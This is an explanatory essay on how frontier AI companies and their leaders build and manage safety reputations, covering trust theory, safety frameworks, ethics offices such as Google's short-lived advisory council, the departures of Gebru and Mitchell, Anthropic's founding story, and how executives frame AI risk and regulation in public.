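# How AI companies manage their safety reputations: leaders' public statements, internal decisions and public trust

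## What a safety reputation is and why AI companies want one

An AI company's safety reputation is how carefully outsiders expect it to handle its technology, based on what they know of its past conduct and statements. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaders of several of these companies warn in public that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and ask outsiders to believe that their own company will handle it with care. Outsiders rely on reputation to judge this because they can check very little for themselves. They cannot watch a model in training or sit in on the meeting where the company decides whether to release it.

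By late 2026 some of these companies were also selling shares to the public. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) described as the largest initial share sale in history. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI's chief executive ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

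The AI company leaders who warn about the technology's dangers are also building it and, in some cases, asking the public to invest in it. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that it is better to have careful developers at the front. A sceptical article on the website The State of AI treats the warnings as a way to stand out from competitors as the safety-conscious lab. Both accounts can be true, because a company can believe its warnings and also profit from them, and the profit is not evidence that it doesn't believe them.

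Most of these reputations depend on a few people. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which calls itself an "AI safety and research company", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared a Nobel prize in chemistry. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Elon Musk heads SpaceX and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which develops its own large models. Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI. In September 2026 he told Herrera, in *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), that the top labs should coordinate on safety, which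 would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Amodei had by then called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, a position that Altman and Musk later backed, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

### Reputation and trust

A company's reputation is what people expect of it, which is different from trust, their willingness to depend on it. People can expect a company to behave well and still decline to depend on it, and many depend on products from companies they think badly of.

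*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, gives the standard account of trust in organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. That last condition fits AI companies rather well, since most outsiders can't monitor them. In this account, trust depends on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at the task in question. Benevolence is a wish to do right by the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

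A public warning of catastrophe can strengthen some of these beliefs and weaken others. A listener may credit the speaker with integrity for saying something awkward, and may also conclude that the company must be very good at what it does if its product is that powerful. The same listener may question the company's goodwill because it keeps building the product. Whether "trust in Anthropic" goes up or down after such a warning therefore depends on which belief matters most to the listener, and a single survey question about trust will not distinguish between them.

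Integrity also depends partly on who is judging, because the principles must be ones that person finds acceptable. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to agree that the US Department of War could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" do so. President Trump called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" who were trying to strong-arm the department. Neither side doubted that Anthropic was sticking to a principle, but Trump rejected the principle, and for anyone who shares his view the refusal counts against the company.

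### The audiences and what they can do

Reputational risk is the chance that an organisation will lose customers, staff, investors or political supporters because its reputation has worsened. These groups want different things and show their displeasure in different ways.

Customers can buy elsewhere. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the Pentagon dispute could lead some customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It is less clear that customers reward a reputation for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on business customers. Those buyers may well prefer a careful supplier, but they mostly need to know whether the model will leak their data or damage their database, which is a very different question from whether it will end civilisation.

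Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave, and a safety reputation can help a company recruit them. In 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, though neither move shows that safety was the reason. A less famous researcher named Coxon did join Anthropic that year for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, which was relaying an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*. He resigned within the year, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quoted his warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives". A safety reputation attracts people who care about the danger, and those people are also inclined to quit over it publicly.

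A company's safety reputation can affect how much investors pay for its shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* described an industry waiting for the listing to show whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price and stood about 14% above it that afternoon, but the first day of trading could hardly settle the question, because a share price reflects everything buyers think about a company, not just its safety. The risk of extinction is especially hard to price, because no investor would survive to profit from a correct bet on it. Investors can sensibly price smaller, earlier events, such as a lawsuit or a ban.

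Investors have little voting power at Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board. Investors who dislike a costly safety decision or a reckless decision can do little except sell their shares. Still, a falling share price puts pressure on the company. Nolan reported that Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to co-found a research company, said working outside a public company leaves room for choices that aren't purely in the firm's financial interest.

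Governments have the most power over AI companies. They write the rules, and lawmakers who believe a company about safety may give it a say in them. They are also large customers. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic evidently regards its safety stance as a political liability as well as an asset. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is evidence against the view that talking about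 danger is just advertising, because advertising doesn't usually lead the federal government to cut a company off.

The general public acts mostly through the other groups, because legislators want to please voters and companies want to keep users. Its attention comes and goes. Semafor judged that Coxon's resignation had spread fears of extinction well beyond the usual circles, to the point where the singer Sheryl Crow joined in.

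### Framing and written promises

Companies choose what to emphasise when they speak to these audiences. Framing means selecting and wording facts so that one cause, culprit or remedy stands out, and a framed statement can be entirely true. "AI could help terrorists make a pathogen" describes the same danger as "AI companies are building systems that could help terrorists make a pathogen", but the first doesn't mention the companies.

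Word counts give a rough view of how OpenAI frames its work. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined what the company published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of 424 website articles, 16 contained any form of the word "ethics". In 2024, the peak year for both words, they counted seven mentions of ethics and 687 of safety. "Ethics" appeared in a larger share of OpenAI's research publications, 31 out of 180. The researchers think the public conversation has narrowed towards safety and risk, at the expense of the vocabulary that academics and campaigners use. They may be right, but the counts can't establish it. "Safety" may be the accurate name for much of the work, and research papers tend to be longer than web articles, so any given word is more likely to appear in them.

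Outsiders can learn more from a public commitment, a promise about future conduct that they can in principle check. The most important kind is the safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. A typical framework names some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must strengthen its security and safeguards, and many frameworks require it to halt release or development until it has done so. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks, counts twelve companies with a published framework, although twenty had agreed to publish one. Nine of the twelve set conditions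 for halting release and eight for halting development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

### When words and conduct part

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation's written rules often have little to do with its daily work. Organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and having them brings legitimacy and resources. But following the rules strictly may get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps them for outsiders, lets staff work as they see fit, and avoids looking too closely at whether the two match. This lasting separation between formal policy and practice is called decoupling. It can happen without anyone lying. At an AI company, for example, the people who write the safety framework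 could be sincere while other people set the release dates.

Ethics washing is the narrower charge that a company uses ethical statements or offices to improve its reputation while they have little effect on its decisions. Wilfley and colleagues describe ethics in such cases as a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint. Showing that the company benefited from looking ethical supports only part of the charge. A critic also has to check whether the statement or office changed any decisions.

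Neither term specifies what anyone intended. Suppose a company promises that an independent organisation such as METR will test every new model before release, and a year later it releases one that no outsider has tested. Its leaders may never have meant to keep the promise, which is deceit. They may have believed in it but avoided asking whether the release schedule left time for testing, which is self-deception. They may have meant it and prepared for it, then skipped the testing when a rival was about to launch. Or they may have found that the outside tests no longer caught anything and replaced them with something better.

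The broken promise by itself does little to help us choose among these four explanations, because all of them would lead us to expect an unexamined release. Much of the useful evidence dates from before the promise was broken.

Evidence of deceit would be private statements or plans from the time of the promise that contradict it, such as a budget with no money for outside testing. Self-deception is harder to detect because the speaker's private statements match the public ones, so a leaked email will make the speaker look honest. The signs are that the company's mistakes repeatedly favor its own interests and that leaders explain away warnings from staff.

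When a company breaks a sincere promise under pressure, there is evidence that it had prepared to keep the promise, a specific pressure that someone can name and date, and usually people inside who objected. Coxon's account fits this pattern. He said the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. He had just left the company, so he had little reason to flatter it, but he is one person and may not have seen the decisions that mattered.

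A revision made for good reason should look different in public from one made to escape a promise. The company announces it before the old rule becomes inconvenient, gives a reason that someone with no stake in the company could accept, and adopts a new rule that addresses the same danger. All twelve frameworks in METR's count include provisions for updates, so a change of text is not in itself a breach. But a company can misuse these provisions, and then the timing of the change is often the best evidence an outsider has. Outsiders can also check whether revisions ever make the rules stricter.

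These explanations can be true of different people in the same company. For example, a chief executive may sincerely make a promise that the head of product never expected to keep.

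## How companies attach ethical standing to founders, ethicists and ethics offices

When an AI company has never faced a hard safety decision, outsiders have little conduct to judge, so they judge its people instead. The company hires someone known for ethical concern, or is founded by such a person, then tells the public about them and gives them some authority over its work. Its reputation then depends on theirs. It benefits when a respected ethicist stays and wins arguments, and can suffer badly if one leaves in anger.

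Hiring a respected ethicist persuades outsiders because the ethicist earned a good reputation elsewhere and could lose it by vouching for a careless company. Outsiders can see the hire immediately, but they mostly can't see how much authority the ethicist has until there is a disagreement. An ethics office that changes decisions can look the same for years as one that only improves the company's image, although Google's best-known attempt at such a body lasted only nine days.

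### Google's advisory council

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had protested against its work on drone imaging for the US military. On 26 March 2019 its president of global affairs announced a council of eight outsiders to help apply them (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google said it planned to publish a summary.

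Two other members were controversial from the start. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and MIT Technology Review pointed out that her appointment was contentious after the drone protests. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding her removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it, according to Common Dreams (2019). Acquisti resigned, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*.

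On 4 April Google ended the council. In a note added to the announcement, it said that "in the current environment" the council could not function as the company had wanted. James wrote in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help Google but had met with hostility.

There is a reasonable case for Google's choice, because its products reach people of all political views and a council drawn from one side would have looked partisan to the other. But a council gives a company standing only with people who accept its members, and the employees who signed did not accept James.

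The dispute over membership drew attention away from what the council could do. Six years later, *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, by Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, used it as the main example of an ethics office without power. The members were unpaid, met four times a year and gave advice that Google's developers were free to ignore. Choosing better members would not have fixed this weakness. The council had no authority to block a Google product, while employees with no formal role in AI ethics were able to end the council in about a week. Still, Walker had presented it as an addition to the company's internal reviews, so its collapse is little evidence of whether those reviews worked.

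### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google also employed ethicists. Margaret Mitchell founded its Ethical AI research team and led it with Timnit Gebru, who was already well known for *Gender Shades* (2018), a study she wrote with Joy Buolamwini. It tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Hiring someone with that record gave Google credibility on the subject where critics doubted it.

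In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models. They argued that these models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google used a model of this type in its search engine. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

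The two sides agree on much of what came next. Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and how they had reached their decision, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also told an internal mailing list that the company's diversity work was achieving nothing. On 2 December, Google ended her employment. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought her departure forward because the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

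They also disagreed about the paper. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that reviewers had received it a day before the deadline but needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that colleagues often submitted papers at similarly short notice and that Google didn't usually enforce the two-week rule. If they were right, the rule doesn't explain the decision. Dean's scientific criticism could still be fair, but missing references are an odd reason to demand that a paper be withdrawn, since authors can add them.

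More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but he did not say Google had been wrong about the paper or the resignation.

In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of her account. Press reports said she had used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Both accounts can be accurate, since an employee who distrusts an internal inquiry has an obvious reason to copy files, and most large companies would object to the copying whatever the motive.

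Google put the engineer Marian Croak in charge of its responsible-AI work, and that May it announced plans to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. These are substantial resources, which suggests the company had not simply lost interest. But a leading conference on fairness in computing suspended Google's sponsorship, and Samy Bengio, the research manager to whom Gebru had reported, resigned. More staff could not easily repair the damage, because critics objected to how Google had treated two of its ethicists when they said something inconvenient, not to how many it employed.

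### Tests for a serious ethics office

Biddle and colleagues wanted a way for people without inside knowledge or technical training to tell whether an ethics office is symbolic. They ignore motives, because outsiders can't observe them, and judge ethics washing only by whether an organisation's behaviour matches the commitment it advertises. A symbolic office claims to promote ethical values but doesn't change what the rest of the organisation does, even if its members are sincere and their advice is excellent.

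Everything then depends on whether the office has power, meaning the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise have done. To say when part of an organisation has it, Biddle and colleagues use a 1971 theory by the organisational researcher David Hickson and others. In this theory a department gains power when other departments depend on it, which requires three things:

- It deals with some uncertainty that matters to the organisation, such as how regulators or the public will react to a product.
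- Nobody else can easily do its job.
- Its work connects with the work of other departments, and the organisation would quickly run into serious trouble if it stopped.

Google's council failed the last test, because its disappearance would not have delayed anything. Several other technology companies have advertised ethics offices and later closed them, apparently without much disruption, which Biddle and colleagues read as a sign that those offices weren't central either.

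The last condition doesn't suit an office whose purpose is to say no. A company that removes such an office may well move faster, at least for a while, and the people who suffer are mostly outside the company. So a review board with a real veto could disappear without disrupting the company at all. Biddle and colleagues have a partial answer. They think an ethics office becomes necessary to a company only under pressure from customers, campaigners, governments, or investors and staff whom the company needs to keep. Without such pressure, a veto is a rather weak form of power because it lasts only as long as management tolerates it.

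Their practical test is a long list of questions for a journalist, auditor or regulator to pursue. Some are about whether there is a genuine office at all, such as whether it states specific values, turns them into requirements for developers, and offers a confidential way to report problems. Others are about power, such as whether projects need the office's approval, whether it can refuse, and whether it ever has. The rest are about its resources and oversight, including its budget, the number of full-time staff, whether employees may criticise the company freely, and the grounds on which the company can dismiss the office's members. Gebru's team would have done well on expertise and full-time staff, but it ran into trouble over the freedom to criticise.

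An ethics office can have power and still help with ethics washing. It may be too small to oversee the company, the company may follow its rulings except when a deadline is close, or managers may capture it and use it to cover up misconduct. The deadline case is probably the most relevant to frontier AI companies, which can carry out real reviews for most of the year but skip them in the week of a rival's launch.

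Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company which advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer questions about it. They treat detailed, favourable answers as a reason to think the office is real, and silence or a link to marketing material as a reason for suspicion. They accept that this reasoning can go wrong, since a conscientious company might answer badly. The opposite mistake, believing an office is real because the company answers well, seems more likely, since large companies employ people who are very good at answering questions. A record of projects that the office refused or changed would be far better evidence than a thoughtful reply.

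### What ethics staff say about their work

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics in technology firms and observed industry workshops and training programmes. They call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because the job involves persuading colleagues to adopt a new practice they haven't asked for.

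Ali and colleagues interviewed the people charged with closing the gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, and identified three obstacles to their work. Companies organise their work around product launches, so an ethics review that might delay one starts at a disadvantage. They also reward staff for improving metrics, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Finally, frequent reorganisations break up the personal relationships that ethics staff rely on because they have little formal authority. An ethics specialist may spend months persuading a product manager to take bias testing seriously, only for that manager to be replaced.

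An ordinary system of deadlines and bonuses is enough to create all of these obstacles, even without cynical executives. Ali and colleagues conclude that people who raise ethical problems take a personal risk, and that the risk is greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

The study doesn't establish how common this is. Twenty-five people are enough to show how the obstacles work but too few to estimate how often ethics staff win, and frustrated employees may be more willing to be interviewed. The study also isn't independent of the events at Google, since anyone doing this work by 2023 would have known what happened to Gebru. But Wilfley and colleagues cite earlier interview research with similar findings. In one study, the staff responsible for ethics had turned it into a matter of managing processes, and in another, AI practitioners felt that more powerful institutions had taken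 the real responsibility away from them.

### Founders as the ethical brand

A founder who runs the company can act on ethical concerns without having to persuade a product manager. Anthropic built its reputation on this advantage. Its founders say they gave up senior positions at OpenAI because it wasn't careful enough, and then built the company they thought should exist. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

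Former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Keach Hagey's account for the *Wall Street Journal*, which To Vima republished in March 2026, adds a long history of quarrels over power and credit. Dario Amodei fought to keep Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, off the language-model project. He was angry that he had not been kept informed about a meeting with Barack Obama. When Sam Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

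Other quarrels in the same account were about principle. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning. Some disputes were both personal and principled. Amodei believed Altman had made conflicting promises about who could be in charge, and a personal grievance about that is hard to separate from a worry about who will control a dangerous technology.

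Hagey relied on interviews with employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, nearly all of whom favor one side. The most useful evidence is a long memo Amodei wrote before he left, in which he contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which research safety and deal with the technology's dangers. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. The safety rationale therefore existed before Anthropic had a brand to protect. Probably nobody can say whether the company has kept to that ratio, because measuring it by spending, staff time or management attention would produce different results.

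By 2026 the story had become a marketing position. According to Hagey, people inside Anthropic described the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and Amodei likened those rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell something harmful. The position seems to help with sales. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited it with winning over big businesses. The Information reported that when a director suggested a charm offensive about benefits such as drug discovery, Amodei refused because the stakes were "more existential". Anthropic later ran a World Cup commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

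When a company builds its brand on one person, that person's enemies become the company's too. Berkowitz's *AI's man of the moment* (September 2026) described three days in which a memo circulating at the White House attacked Amodei as the face of effective altruism, *Saturday Night Live* mocked him as barely able to finish a sentence without predicting everyone's death, and President Trump had him to dinner. Anthropic says he sympathises with some of effective altruism's ideas but doesn't identify as a member of the movement. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page, the company's prospectus lists his reputation among its risk factors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that by summer 2026 the company was cut off from much of its industry and was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign an open letter led by the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

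Founders can overrule everyone else at their company, including people who disagree with them about safety, which Google's ethicists could not do. Founders also profit when the company grows. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. On this reasoning, anything that helps a careful company grow makes the world safer. That could be correct, but it would be just as convincing to a founder who was wrong, so outsiders can't take the founder's confidence as evidence.

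In *The Atlantic*, Wong's *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (2026) complains that the company loudly warns of AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down". Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan in response that commercial success is part of the plan. By showing that a careful company can succeed, Anthropic hopes to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". This theory gains support if rivals adopt costly precautions after Anthropic does, while the critics' view gains support if rivals only speed up to catch it.

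Anthropic also has an ethicist in the more usual sense. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy and previously worked at OpenAI, has led the company's work on the character of its Claude models and was the main author of the document that sets out the values it wants them to have. The press often describes her as teaching Claude right from wrong. By the tests of Biddle and colleagues, her position looks much stronger than that of Google's council. She works full time, few people could replace her, and her writing is used to train the models rather than put in a report that developers can ignore. But a company could give a philosopher great freedom to decide how a model should behave while keeping her out of decisions about whether to build or release it.

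### Whether a good name protects or exposes

If a company gains ethical standing, that could help or hurt it when something goes wrong. Research on other industries supports both the idea that people may give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt and the idea that they may punish it harder for disappointing them.

In *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild studied recalls in the US car industry between 1975 and 1999 and found that carmakers with better reputations for quality lost more market share after a recall. They argue that buyers pay a premium for a reliable brand and notice when it fails, but are not surprised by a defect in a car with a poor reputation. The size of the loss also depended on how easily buyers could find a substitute.

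In 2009, Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen published a study of 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They measured how far each company's share price moved when the news came out, compared with what the wider market would have predicted. Companies with a record of good works for society at large, such as charitable giving, lost less value. Treating customers, suppliers and other trading partners well gave no such protection. The study was based on the idea that goodwill works like insurance, because people who have seen a company do good with nothing obvious to gain are more inclined to blame harm on clumsiness than on malice.

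The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different kinds of reputation. The carmakers were known for quality and failed at it, while the companies in the second study were known for general decency and often got into trouble over something unrelated. The first study also measured the reactions of car buyers deciding what to drive, and the second measured those of investors estimating future profits. Neither studied AI, but together they suggest that an AI company's safety reputation might soften the reaction to a copyright lawsuit against it and worsen the reaction to a dangerous failure of its model.

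Anthropic's experience in 2026 loosely fits this pattern, since the harshest judgments came from people who had expected the most of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Disappointment may explain these reactions, but Anthropic was also at the front of the race, and anyone who thinks the race will end in disaster has reason to worry most about the leader, whatever its reputation.

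Customers, by contrast, kept buying despite the bad press. Berkowitz reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $100 billion a year, over ten times the level of a year before. The product worked and had suffered no failure comparable to a recall, so we can't yet judge from customers' loyalty how they would respond to one.

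## How company leaders describe the dangers of AI to the public

Five arguments recur in most of what leaders of AI companies write about the dangers of their technology. They say that catastrophe is possible, that a less careful rival would lead if they stopped, that the benefits justify continuing, that government should set the rules, and that everyone should slow down together. Each argument is a frame, because it draws attention to one cause or remedy, and leaders usually combine several. Some, such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, play down catastrophe and warn about other things.

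### The recurring frames

In a 38-page essay in January 2026, Dario Amodei argued that catastrophe is possible. He warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). One sentence that the press picked up begins "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". It doesn't mention that Anthropic and a few competitors are the ones handing over that power. Amodei was more open about the companies' role elsewhere. Quartz noted that he described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap".

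Some of his staff are more specific. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making models reliably pursue the aims people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

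The argument about rivals usually refers to China. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But the same argument can support racing as fast as possible. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, used it that September to reject any pause, because "the Chinese won't pause". To justify a careful company like Anthropic with this argument, Amodei also has to show that a company can stay careful while keeping up with rivals, which outsiders find very hard to check.

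Leaders who argue that AI's benefits justify continuing to develop it mostly talk about medicine. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He said his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Sam Altman told Bloomberg Television in September 2026 that the industry, including OpenAI, had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*. He may be right, but poor explanation may not be the only reason for public opposition, since some opponents may understand the benefits and still not want a data centre next door.

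By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for regulation in writing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Altman proposed a US-led forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. The forum would set standards and share AI technology with countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Demis Hassabis published his plan on 14 July.

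Another column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series compared the three plans. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block the release of a dangerous model from the agency's first day. Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body that US brokers fund to police themselves under federal oversight. His version would begin with voluntary reviews that might become compulsory. Altman wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three leaders can truthfully say they support regulation, but only Amodei's agency could, from the start, certainly stop a company from releasing a model that had failed a test.

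Employees as well as leaders called for everyone to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. This explanation is reasonable, and it also lets a company call for a slowdown while continuing at full speed without contradicting itself.

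According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, by June Anthropic had published a call for a coordinated "slowdown or pause", released its most capable public model to date and filed confidential papers for a share sale, all within about two weeks. OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow development, and filed its own papers the same day.

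### Huang and Zuckerberg

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called other AI leaders' warnings irresponsible and said "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He accepts that safety concerns are legitimate but thinks engineers should address them by testing products properly under existing laws. On a podcast that month, he said that if labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

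Huang's claim of a zero chance by 2030 doesn't cover anything after 2030, or a disaster that kills a million people. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that Huang had shortly before said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control, which is close to what Amodei was asking for. Huang has since told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown would probably hurt its sales. Huang's reassurance is therefore as open as Amodei's warnings to the objection that the speaker has an interest in the outcome.

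Zuckerberg worries about who will control the technology. In the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July 2026, he asked whether a few institutions would restrict superintelligence or whether it would be "a tool that empowers everyone", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that in August he published an essay calling too much control by one entity the biggest risk, and said Meta would resume releasing some open models. Anyone can download, modify and run an open model, so its maker can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had written that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025).

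Meta's critics don't accept that wide access to superintelligent AI keeps people in charge. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". Even if a billion people each had a superintelligent assistant, the assistants could end up making all the important decisions.

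Axios' *AI's manifesto war* called these positions "competing theories of danger", and each theory suits the company whose leader holds it. Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Huang fears gatekeepers, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to build. Altman, who sells closed models and also supports investment in open ones, wants the government to have an emergency brake. Financial interest could explain the match, but people also start companies that fit what they already believe. Someone who thought open models were dangerous, for example, would be unlikely to found a company that gives them away.

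### OpenAI's changing vocabulary

Leaders choose their words most carefully in essays and interviews. The best source on a company's everyday language is the case study of OpenAI by Wilfley and colleagues, who found the word "ethics" in very few of the company's website articles. They also compared those articles, written for a general audience, with OpenAI's research publications.

The researchers grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and counted how often each concept appeared each year. They then used software to sort common two- and three-word phrases by meaning, without deciding the categories in advance. Finally, they read the articles and papers that mentioned ethics, noting where the word appeared and what OpenAI used it for. At least two of the researchers discussed each doubtful case.

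OpenAI rarely used the word "safety" on its website between 2016 and 2018. In 2019 the word mostly described technical tests, such as a training environment called Safety Gym. Over the next three years OpenAI began writing about safety incidents and bounties. Its use of "safety" rose about fivefold in 2023 and 2024, and the word now often appeared alongside mentions of risk and committees. "Risk" reached 386 mentions in 2024. "Alignment" barely appeared before 2019 and rose to 57 mentions by 2022.

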